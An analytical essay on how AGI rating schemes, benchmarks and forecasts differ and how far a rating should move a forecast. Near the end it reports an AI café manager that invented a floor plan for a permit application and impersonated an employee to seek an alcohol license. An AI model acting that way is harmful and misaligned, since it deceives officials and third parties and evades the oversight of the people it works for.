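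Adding longer tasks only extends the old scale, but adding tasks that require judgement changes what it measures. A model could do worse on the new set than on the old one because it was already weak at judgement. The lower score would reveal that weakness, but it wouldn't mean that METR had overestimated the model's coding ability.

### OpenAI's stages and its later milestones

OpenAI seems to have moved away from its five stages without formally replacing them or, as far as is known, announcing that it has dropped them. In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, it reported its progress in other terms, saying it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

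Neither milestone has a stage number. The intern seems to fit both stage three, Agents, because it does work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and stage four, Innovators, because it contributes to research. The change leaves o1, at stage two, as the last model clearly placed on the scale, so the stages can't be used to measure how much OpenAI's models have improved since 2024.

The new milestones are narrower than the stages, and OpenAI set a deadline for the second, so outsiders will at least know when to expect a claim of success. But OpenAI decides whether it has met its own definition, as it did with the stages.

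### Moving the goalposts

When a system passes a test and people then ask for a harder one, the system's supporters often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar complaint about AGI, calling it "a constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria shift whenever AI masters another skill. Their own scheme fixes the list of abilities but lets graders use the best tests available at the time, so a model's score could still change as the tests improve.

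The reply to the accusation is that a passed test may have measured less than people thought. Morris and colleagues make this argument about the Turing Test, in which a person questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They write that modern language models pass some versions of the test, so passing it is clearly not enough to establish AGI. By itself, that reasoning is circular, because it assumes that the models aren't AGI. Their other objection, that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, is much better. Some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, believed that it understood them.

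Two questions help to separate a moved goalpost from a better test:

- Did anyone state the new criterion before the result came in?
- What happens to the ratings of people and older systems under the new criterion?

If the old test was flawed, older systems that benefited from the flaw should also lose credit when it is fixed. A new criterion looks like an excuse if it is held against only the latest system when older ones have the same weakness. If most people fail the new criterion, it no longer tests for human-level intelligence, though it may be a good test of something else.

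It is fair to object that a machine can pass the Turing Test by fooling people without being intelligent. ELIZA's success was evidence of this problem decades before language models arrived, and discounting conversations that only fool people lowers ELIZA's rating as well as the language models' ratings. It doesn't change people's ratings, since nobody thinks people are intelligent only because they can pass for human.

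ARC-AGI-2 also does fairly well. ARC Prize was already preparing it when o3 took the first test, although Chollet had seen o3's score on that test before he predicted that it would do badly on the new one. The old test's weakness against brute-force search had been visible since the 2020 contest. The new puzzles are hard for older models too, but ordinary people can solve many of them.

When Sam Altman said at GPT-5's launch that the model lacked continual learning, he was applying a much older requirement for AGI, not adding a new one. Morris and colleagues cite a 2015 book by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who described AGI as able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person. GPT-4 also fails this requirement, and nearly all people meet it.

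A criterion for AGI can be set before a model is released and still require more than most people can do. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. The timing means the tasks weren't a reaction to GPT-4. But most people can't write such a program, so they would fail a test that required all five tasks.

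METR applied the same formula to every model when it made its March fix. Removing the penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of weak models, though it lowered the scores of the best models most. That drop might look suspicious because METR made the fix after publishing the results, but the order of events matters much less when someone can show the error and correct it for every model.

Days after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company's Jason Kwon said an AGI must solve longstanding challenges. This was a poor test because it wasn't in OpenAI's charter and very few people could meet it. But GPT-4 also fell short of the charter's definition, so a rating can still be right after the criteria change.

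The two questions are less useful when the original criterion was as vague as "human-level problem-solving". After seeing a result, OpenAI could choose a strict or a loose reading and say it had meant that all along. Writing down the standard before testing the model, with an example of a result that would fail it, would prevent this.

### What a re-rating should record

A re-rating should come with four details:

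- **Model version:** the exact release, such as the March or November 2023 version of GPT-4, and any setting that affects the result.
- **Scheme version:** the edition of the definitions, tasks, cut-offs and scoring formula. "Time Horizon 1.1" isn't quite enough for METR's results, because the values changed in March 2026 while the name stayed the same.
- **Harness:** which one the rater used. On METR's old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect.
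- **Date:** when the rater tested the model, as well as when the rating appeared.

With these details, Opus 4.5's second result would read "Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 before the March 2026 correction, Inspect, January 2026: 320 minutes". The label is long, but it would keep readers from mistaking the later figure of 294 minutes for a decline in the model.

A revised rating should appear next to the old one, with the reason for the change. METR did this in January 2026, when it published its old and new time horizons side by side and reported how many tasks it had added, removed and altered. Readers could see that GPT-5's horizon had risen by 55% although the model had not changed.

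## Whether the schemes disagree about the models or about the word AGI

Two raters who give the same model opposite verdicts may disagree about what it can do, or only about what to call it. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to tell the difference, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet mostly agree about its size and orbit, so little of their dispute would remain without the word "planet". An argument about whether Oswald killed Kennedy would continue without the word "killed", because the two sides agree on what it means and disagree about what happened.

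With AI ratings, the ban needs to cover "AGI", "human-level" and the names of the levels. The rater then has to answer three questions:

- **What can the model do?** The answer should name tasks and, if it compares the model with people, say which people.
- **For whom?** An expert who spots mistakes can get good work out of a model that would mislead a beginner.
- **How reliably?** A model might succeed once in ten tries, half the time or nearly always.

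If both restated claims could be true of the same model, the raters disagree about words. If they couldn't, there is something to test.

### Two pairs of verdicts

| Verdict | Restated without the word AGI |
|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI" | On most non-physical tasks, the model does at least as well as an unskilled person but worse than the median skilled adult. |
| "57%" | The model earned 57 of 100 points on tasks that a highly proficient adult could do, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. |
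| "o3 is AGI" | o3 answers questions on a very wide range of subjects better than human experts do, though it makes mistakes. |
| "o3 is not AGI" | o3 fails many puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. |

Todd cites the first two verdicts together when he argues that AI is not yet AGI. The 57% score is for GPT-5, which isn't among DeepMind's examples, but if a rater called GPT-5 an Emerging AGI, the label and the score could easily both be correct. Even a score of 100% might not contradict the label, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialized professional know-how. If most of the tasks on DeepMind's unwritten list were like preparing company accounts, a model could match an educated adult in all ten domains and still do worse than the median accountant.

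A conflict is more likely at the bottom of the scale. An unskilled person can learn a routine and use it days later, while GPT-5 got no points for storing memories. Morris and colleagues leave open whether learning new skills is required. If it is, GPT-5 might not reach even Emerging. If it isn't, GPT-5 probably keeps its level under the "most tasks" rule, since one failure among many wouldn't lower it.

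The two claims about o3 are also compatible. Tyler Cowen, who called o3 an AGI, admitted that fairly simple questions could trick it, and François Chollet, who said it wasn't one, called it a big milestone. The main factual question left is whether o3's answers were better than the experts', which Chollet's puzzles can't settle. A fair test would have specialists write the questions, o3 and other specialists answer them, and a third group grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Cowen's claim also depends on who reads the answers, because a reader who can't judge an answer about Russian painters may be impressed by a wrong one.

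People can still draw false conclusions from a purely verbal dispute. Someone who hears that o3 is an AGI may expect it to handle an unfamiliar job, and someone who hears that it isn't may expect it to be a poor research assistant. Neither expectation follows from the restated claims.

### Agreement on order and agreement on level

Two rating schemes can rank two models in the same order but disagree about whether either has reached AGI. Similarly, if one of two thermometers reads ten degrees too high, both will show the same room as warmer, but they may differ on whether either room is above freezing.

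Hendrycks and colleagues score GPT-5 30 points above GPT-4. METR also ranks GPT-5 higher, with a time horizon of 214 minutes against about 3.5 for GPT-4 in its January 2026 estimates. DeepMind's published examples don't show how it would rank the two, because the general AI systems in its table all share one cell and none is newer than 2023. Even if DeepMind rated both models Emerging, that wouldn't contradict a 30-point gap, because the level covers such a wide range.

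It can also be unclear which of two models ranks higher. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against treating intelligence as a line along which AI advances, because AI can combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Suppose one model scores 10 in mathematics and 3 in vision, while another scores 6 in both. The first is ahead on the ordinary mean, 6.5 to 6, but behind on the geometric mean, 5.5 to 6. This problem doesn't arise between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain, but it could arise between rival models released in the same month.

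### Why a handful of models can't show that the schemes agree

Psychologists check whether different tests of the same ability give similar results, a property they call convergent validity. If people who do well on one test of reasoning also do well on another, that is some evidence that both measure reasoning. Researchers could check AGI schemes the same way, by rating many models on each and comparing the results.

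The known placements can't show whether the schemes rank models in the same order, because no two of the three main schemes have rated the same pair of models. A few more ratings wouldn't help much. Two unrelated schemes would put two models in the same order half the time by luck, and three models one time in six. With five models the chance falls to one in 120, but a match would still rule out only luck. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 were released in that order and improved along the way, so any measure that grew between 2023 and 2025, such as the number of people using ChatGPT, would rank them the same way.

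A useful comparison would therefore need many models of about the same age. If two schemes' scores for five models had a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anything from weakly negative to almost perfect. With 30 models, the interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.90. If DeepMind's scheme puts every model at level 1, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of each set of ratings and the spread of DeepMind's ratings would be zero.

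Even strong agreement between the schemes wouldn't prove that they measure general intelligence. Krakauer summarizes a 2019 argument by Chollet that developers can produce skill with enough training data, without any general ability to reason. Two schemes would agree if both rewarded heavily practiced tasks. A test designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. A person who repeats a list of words from earlier in a conversation is using memory, but a model may still have the whole conversation in its input.

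### Whether the schemes measure the same thing at all

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that DeepMind's levels, the percentage score and Chollet's puzzles are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. The study sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement. It then applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The evidence about the systems comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

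| Family | Example | What counts | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | a composite of common definitions | doing tasks as well as people or better | yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | doing most economically valuable work | undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Capability ontology | DeepMind's Levels of AGI | position on a grid of depth and breadth | no, the systems are only "Emerging" |
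| Psychometric parity | Hendrycks and colleagues' score | matching an educated adult across the whole profile | no, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Chollet's ARC-AGI | learning new tasks efficiently | no, the best 2025 competition entry scored about 24% |

A sixth position, which Aguilera Briones calls deflationary, rejects the idea of a shared definition and so gives no yes or no.

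The most useful finding is that a claim comparing a model to a "well-educated adult" can be true if the model only has to beat such a person on a suitable selection of tasks, but false if it has to match the person on all tasks. Someone can therefore defend the claim in the weaker sense while listeners take it in the stronger one.

Aguilera Briones also grades each family on whether it has a clear test, requires breadth, takes a position on autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison and stays stable over time. No family gets top marks on all five. Performance superiority does worst, with four low grades, but Aguilera Briones wrote the example used for that family because no single person or company had proposed that wording. A defender of the family might have written a stronger example.

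One person chose, sorted and graded the definitions, and Aguilera Briones accepts that nobody knows whether other graders would agree. Some probably wouldn't. The study gives the percentage score its highest grade for having a reproducible test, although at least 30 of the 100 points have no numerical cut-off. It also describes people in the 2023 argument over "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 as largely agreeing about what the model did, which overlooks the factual dispute over whether GPT-4 could solve new problems.

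The schemes could measure three different quantities and still rank most models alike. Height and weight are different, for example, but taller people tend to be heavier.

### Definitions that come apart as models improve

Toner explains that the differences between definitions matter more than they used to because AI's abilities are jagged, so years could separate the first definition a system meets from the last. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, it might have met all the common definitions at about the same time. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". People could point at it from far away and be understood, but today's systems are inside it, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others.

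Her account also suggests that more evidence about capabilities could eventually settle the argument, even if nobody ever agreed on a definition, because a system that met every serious definition would leave little to dispute.

Toner would rather drop the term AGI and name a milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Those would be fairly easy to recognize. Another of her suggestions, AI that is as adaptable as humans, would still require specifying which humans and which tasks.

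Morris and colleagues would keep the term "AGI" and attach a level to it, so that rival definitions can coexist on one scale. They match "Competent AGI" to definitions by Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan and Mustafa Suleyman, and the higher "Exceptional AGI" to the definition in OpenAI's charter. This works when definitions differ mainly in how well a system must perform, but it works less well for Suleyman's, which comes with a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The test fits poorly with a level set at the median, because most skilled investors would fail it.

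Chollet's definition is even harder to fit on DeepMind's scale. A system that learned unfamiliar puzzles as quickly as a person but knew no law, medicine or history would do well by his standard and badly by DeepMind's.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that there is already enough evidence to conclude that AGI exists. According to a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from behavior and should judge machines the same way. Johnson reports that they look for breadth across subjects and depth within them, but don't require perfection, a body or humanlike thinking. She also mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took the language model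 GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature* in April 2026, Alfredo Vannacci objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the mind produces intelligent behavior, but we built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, or pieces of text. He thinks this mechanism explains their behavior, so we don't need to assume they are intelligent.

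His reply doesn't dispute anything the models can do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, thinking in the way people do, from human-level intelligence, thinking as well as they do. Chen and colleagues claim human-level intelligence, while Vannacci's objection is about how the behavior comes about. His standard also seems to imply that a complete explanation of the brain would remove the need to call people intelligent. He could answer that people qualify whatever neuroscience discovers, because the concept comes from human intelligence, but then his standard would apply only to machines.

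The other reply is partly about facts. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI historically meant flexible competence across many environments, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening that meaning. But Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, who also required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed.

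Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that models become unreliable in situations that differ modestly from their tests, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They also point out that few companies report meaningful returns from AI, but this is weaker evidence because a capable system may go unused for legal or organizational reasons.

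The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues concede that language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", but they deny that intelligence requires either. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

Other readers found the definition inconsistent. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do but call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require a body, although some human cognitive tasks involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Karthik Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, admires the article but accepts only a "jagged" and "operational" AGI, and says that AGI without those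 qualifiers isn't far away.

Chen and colleagues make a good case that the leading models have breadth and depth. The case for "almost all cognitive tasks" is much weaker, because Todd lists managing projects that last more than a couple of days among the things that early 2026 models did worse than nearly everyone.

### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to measure performance, and the limits on time, computing power and tools. Without these, he writes, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". His basic measure of generality is an average:

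G = the expected performance on a task drawn at random from the chosen mix

Suppose a model answers 95% of short questions correctly and completes 20% of week-long projects. If 90% of the tasks are short questions and the rest are week-long projects, G is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5%. If only 30% are short questions, G is 42.5%. The same model could therefore be called "general" under the first mix of tasks but not the second.

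Majumdar also proves that very small changes to the mix of tasks can change whether a model passes. With a cut-off of 87%, for example, the model passes when short questions make up 90% of the mix and fails when they make up 89%. In a simple average like this, though, such a small change matters only to a model already close to the cut-off.

In Majumdar's notation, the percentage score is an average over a fixed mix of ten domains, while DeepMind's rule resembles his alternative measure, the level of performance that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind have fixed neither the tasks nor the share, so by Majumdar's standard their levels are only partly defined.

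People who share a rough idea of the tasks can understand each other without a formula, so "undefined" is too strong for everyday use. Some comparisons also don't depend on how the tasks are weighted. A second model that answered 80% of the questions and completed 10% of the projects would score lower than the first under every weighting. Two models can therefore sometimes be ranked even when the level each one gets depends entirely on the choice of tasks.

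### What remains to be tested

Whether a model can learn from experience is a factual question under any definition of AGI. Todd wrote in early 2026 that models couldn't learn from experience beyond the week or so that fits in their context window. A tester could teach a model an office's procedures, give it a month of other work and then see whether it still followed them. The tester would have to specify whether the model was allowed to keep notes. Whatever people called it, a model that passed only with notes would be useful to an employer who allowed them.

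Reliability over long tasks is a second one, and small error rates greatly affect it. If a task has 100 steps, each step must succeed, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes will do better, so testers need to run whole tasks instead of multiplying the results of short ones.

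People also disagree about how well models handle new situations. In September 2026, after Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games with ARC Prize's Standard harness. That result makes it hard to argue that models fail whenever a problem is new, but games with clear rules are very different from a hospital ward.

Whether a model knows when it might be wrong is just as testable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often matched, but the models tended to answer confidently where the evidence was thin, while people tended to withhold judgment. The researchers take this as a sign that models judge differently from people. A tester can also measure this difference in behavior by checking whether a model is right nine times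 out of ten when it claims to be 90% sure.

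## How far one rating should move a forecast

When a rater calls a model an AGI, the label is evidence about what the model can do. How far it should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio: the probability that the rater would give the label if a claim about the model is true, divided by the probability that the rater would give it if the claim is false. To update a forecast, turn the starting probability into odds and multiply:

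odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is a 50% chance that a model can finish week-long projects with only spot checks from a person. Suppose also that a rater gives the AGI label to 60% of the models that can do this and to 30% of the models that can't. If the rater gives this model the label, the odds go from even to 2 to 1 (0.60 / 0.30 = 2), and the probability rises to 67%.

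Withholding the label is also evidence. The same rater withholds it from 40% of the capable models and 70% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 0.57. That would lower the probability that a model is capable from 50% to 36%.

How far a label should move a forecast also depends on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 2 takes a skeptic from 10% to 18% and an enthusiast from 90% to 95%. They still disagree about the model even though both have responded correctly to the label.

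A rating that matches what forecasters expected should hardly change their forecasts. Wiblin (2026) applies this to the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months, which impressed him, but he had predicted it and so had no reason to change his forecast. Useful AI agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, which did lead him to change it. Altogether, he brought his forecast for AGI forward by about a year. By the same reasoning, we learn little when someone who called the last model an AGI says the same of the next one.

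No one appears to have measured a likelihood ratio for any of the AGI schemes, so a reader has to estimate one. Conditional forecasts can help. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey asked them to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. Someone whose forecast would rise from 20% to 50% on seeing a result is using a likelihood ratio of 4, because the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. METR notes significant disagreement about how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do AI research, so two people could reasonably apply quite different ratios to the same result.

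### A second label from the same benchmarks

Suppose a second rater also calls the model an AGI after looking at the same benchmark results as the first. On its own, this label might also have a ratio of 2. But you already know about the first label, so the ratio depends on how often the second rater agrees with the first when the claim is true and how often when it is false. If those rates are 88% and 80%, the ratio is only 1.1. The odds rise from 2:1 to 2.2:1, and the probability rises from 67% to 69%.

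Treating the two labels as independent would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The extra 11 points would come from counting the same benchmark results twice. If those results are misleading, perhaps because the answers were in the model's training data, they will mislead both raters.

A news story that repeats a rating has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however many outlets carry it. A second rater with different evidence deserves much more weight. For example, someone who has spent a month giving the model real projects could catch weaknesses that the benchmarks miss.

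### Ratings that can't separate the leading models

DeepMind gave the Emerging AGI label to the leading chatbots of 2023 and has not published a higher rating for any general system since. If every leading model gets this label whether or not it can finish week-long projects, the probability of the label is 1 in both cases, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 as well. The label still distinguishes a language model from a chess program, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two language models or decide whether this year's model is ready for longer projects than last year's model.

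A percentage score can separate two models only if the gap between them is larger than the error. The error in Hendrycks and colleagues' published totals is unknown, so suppose that each total has a standard error of 5 points and that the errors are independent. The standard error of the difference between two models is then √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is more than four times that, so it is very unlikely to be noise, but a 5-point gap could easily be. Under these assumptions, two models would need to be about 14 points apart to pass the usual 95% test.

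A real gap between two models' scores may still have little to do with what is being forecast. Much of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 comes from mathematics and hearing. Neither ability would help GPT-5 remember on Thursday what a client asked for on Monday, and both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

### Extending the line from 27% and 57%

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 more months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

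But any number of curves pass through two points. If the score grew by the same proportion each month instead of the same number of points, it would reach 100% in mid-2027. A logistic (S-shaped) curve would reach 90% in 2029 and never quite get to 100%. All three curves fit the two scores perfectly, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

The domain scores are another reason to distrust the straight line. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, long-term memory storage stayed at 0 out of 10, memory retrieval at 4 and speed at 3. If you draw a separate straight line for each domain and cap it at 10, those three lines are flat. The total then reaches about 74% in early 2029, when the single line reaches 100%. The total stops rising at 77%, near the end of 2032.

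| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One straight line through the totals | 100% in early 2029 |
| Same proportional growth each month | 100% in mid-2027 |
| S-shaped curve | 90% in 2029, never quite 100% |
| A straight line for each domain | about 74% in early 2029, never above 77% |

The last method isn't a good forecast either, because a zero for both models doesn't show how fast memory will improve once somebody finds a technique that works. The score could then jump by several points in one release. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because problems such as made-up answers and continual learning remained unsolved. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, would do better with an agent's software around it, especially on memory, but he highly doubted it would get full marks. He also suspected that 100% wouldn't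 be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

AI can become useful without a breakthrough, even if it scores zero for memory. Wiblin recalls that in autumn 2025 many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance such as continual learning. Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were enthusiastic about agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, although as far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning. A forecaster who took the zero to mean that AI couldn't yet do significant jobs would not have predicted this.

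### Forecasts under different definitions

Published forecasts for AGI are decades apart, partly because they are about different events. Four of them show the range:

| Event | What has to happen | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | One system passes tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | median of September 3, 2027 |
| "Minimal AGI" | An AI agent can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
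| "First general AI system" | One system passes harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | median of November 8, 2030 |
| AGI, as judged by an expert panel | An affordable system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work | median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first and third are questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with values from October 2026. An early version of the first, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four requirements:

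- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

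The tests in the question were supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The question originally described a system that passed as "an artificial general intelligence", but the current title describes it as only weakly general. A very capable model could also fail because its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more.

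To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio and has judges who try to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives the other requirements as a score of at least 90% on a broad academic test and the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model Ferrari. A second Longterm Wiki summary adds a programming benchmark. The main AGI schemes leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100% with Hendrycks and colleagues' method and still fail the model car requirement. Longterm Wiki also warns that a system might meet every requirement and still not be independent enough to replace workers.

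Both questions are on the same site and each has about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, so most of the three-year gap between their medians probably comes from the criteria. The gap was wider in October 2025, when the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed medians of October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one. Since then, the median for the harder question has become more than two and a half years earlier, while the other has become about six weeks earlier.

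The even odds on "minimal AGI" come from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the researchers behind its Levels of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he would accept that a system had reached that level if it passed tests of all typical human cognitive tasks and teams with full access to it then failed to find a weak point after months of searching. This is stricter than it sounds, because one simple task that the system kept failing would presumably count as a weak point. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with his forecast and thought it premature to declare that AGI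 had arrived.

Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, has changed his forecast much more. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI in two to three years, after saying five to ten in December 2025. His forecast and Legg's are not independent, because they work at the same company and presumably see many of the same unpublished results. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

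The latest of the four dates goes with the most demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that beat nearly all accountants and lawyers wouldn't qualify if it fell short in some other office job. The panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that such a system exists.

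The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a median year of 2050. People often leave out that condition. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The panel's 75% point, under the same condition, is 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Legg's forecast of 50% by 2028 has no such condition, so the gap between the two forecasts is larger than the 22 years from 2028 to 2050.

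The panel's superforecasters used the same definition and gave 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' 2050. This suggests that the definition accounts for a large part of the gap between 2050 and the Metaculus dates, though Metaculus forecasters may also be more optimistic. Finding out would require asking the same people all four questions.

Recent experience gives some reason to think 2050 is too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that could already manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the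 most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This record supports making the panel's dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, because progress on software tests may not predict well how long the last few occupations will take.

### Results on tasks close to the outcome

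Someone who wants to know whether a model can finish week-long projects should look for results on week-long projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capable model finishes 80% of them and an incapable one finishes 30%. If a new model finishes eight out of ten, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.7)², or about 200. That would take you from even odds to more than 99%, compared with 67% for the label in the earlier example.

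Ten projects are much less informative if the alternative is a mediocre model. The same result has a ratio of only 2.5 against a model that finishes 60% of projects. The projects also need to differ from one another and resemble the ones you care about, since ten variations on one website would be closer to one project than to ten.

Wiblin collects several attempts to test AI on realistic work:

| Test | What the AI does | Result by mid-2026 |
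|---|---|---|
| GDPval | well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | graders prefer the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | about $10,000, where the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files | Claude Fable 5 completes everything in about 3% of the tasks |
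| A café in Stockholm | manages staff, supplies and permits | the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 3% on AA-Briefcase, far lower than its GDPval result alone would have suggested. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because GDPval's graders, which are now AI, pick the better of two answers, while the AA-Briefcase score counts only tasks in which the model met every requirement. A model that met each of 50 requirements 93% of the time would meet all 50 only about 3% of the time, assuming independent errors. Wiblin gives no human result on AA-Briefcase for comparison.

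The café is the closest of the four to a real job. The AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol license. These two failures are directly relevant to the claim about spot checks, because a person who checked in once a week could easily have missed them. The café's financial results are weaker evidence, since many cafés run by people fail too.

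METR's time horizons are more precise than the café but less like most jobs. The tasks are mostly clearly specified software work, which companies can train models on intensively because a computer can check the answers. Wiblin adds that the people who set the time for each task were new to the code, and that an employee who knew it well might in some cases take a tenth as long. A 40-hour task on METR's scale could then be half a day's work for that employee. He also passes on METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer could get the second third done by letting the model try again, but would still need a person for the tasks it never completes.

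There is little evidence of how well any of these tests predict what happens later. Trends in test results did better than public opinion in one recent case. The public considered GPT-5 a flop, but Wiblin points out that it was in line with the existing trend in AI capabilities, and enthusiasm for agents followed within months. But excellent results on clean, well-specified tasks have not yet carried over to messy ones like running a café. Wiblin thinks AI is improving at both kinds of task but says nobody has a test that can show whether the gap is closing. No known study compares AGI labels with task results as predictors of later outcomes, so the case for task results depends mainly on their similarity to what is being forecast.

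Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack power grids and financial systems. A forecast about cyberattacks should draw on hacking tests, because a model with no long-term memory and a total AGI score of 57% might still be very good at hacking.

### When a label still helps

Most people who need some view of AI will never read ten domain scores or work out what a 50% time horizon means. A school principal deciding whether to revise a course may have ten minutes for the subject. Because a careful rater has already interpreted the tests, a label with a likelihood ratio of 2 gives the principal better guidance than no evidence, and possibly better guidance than benchmark results the principal would misinterpret.

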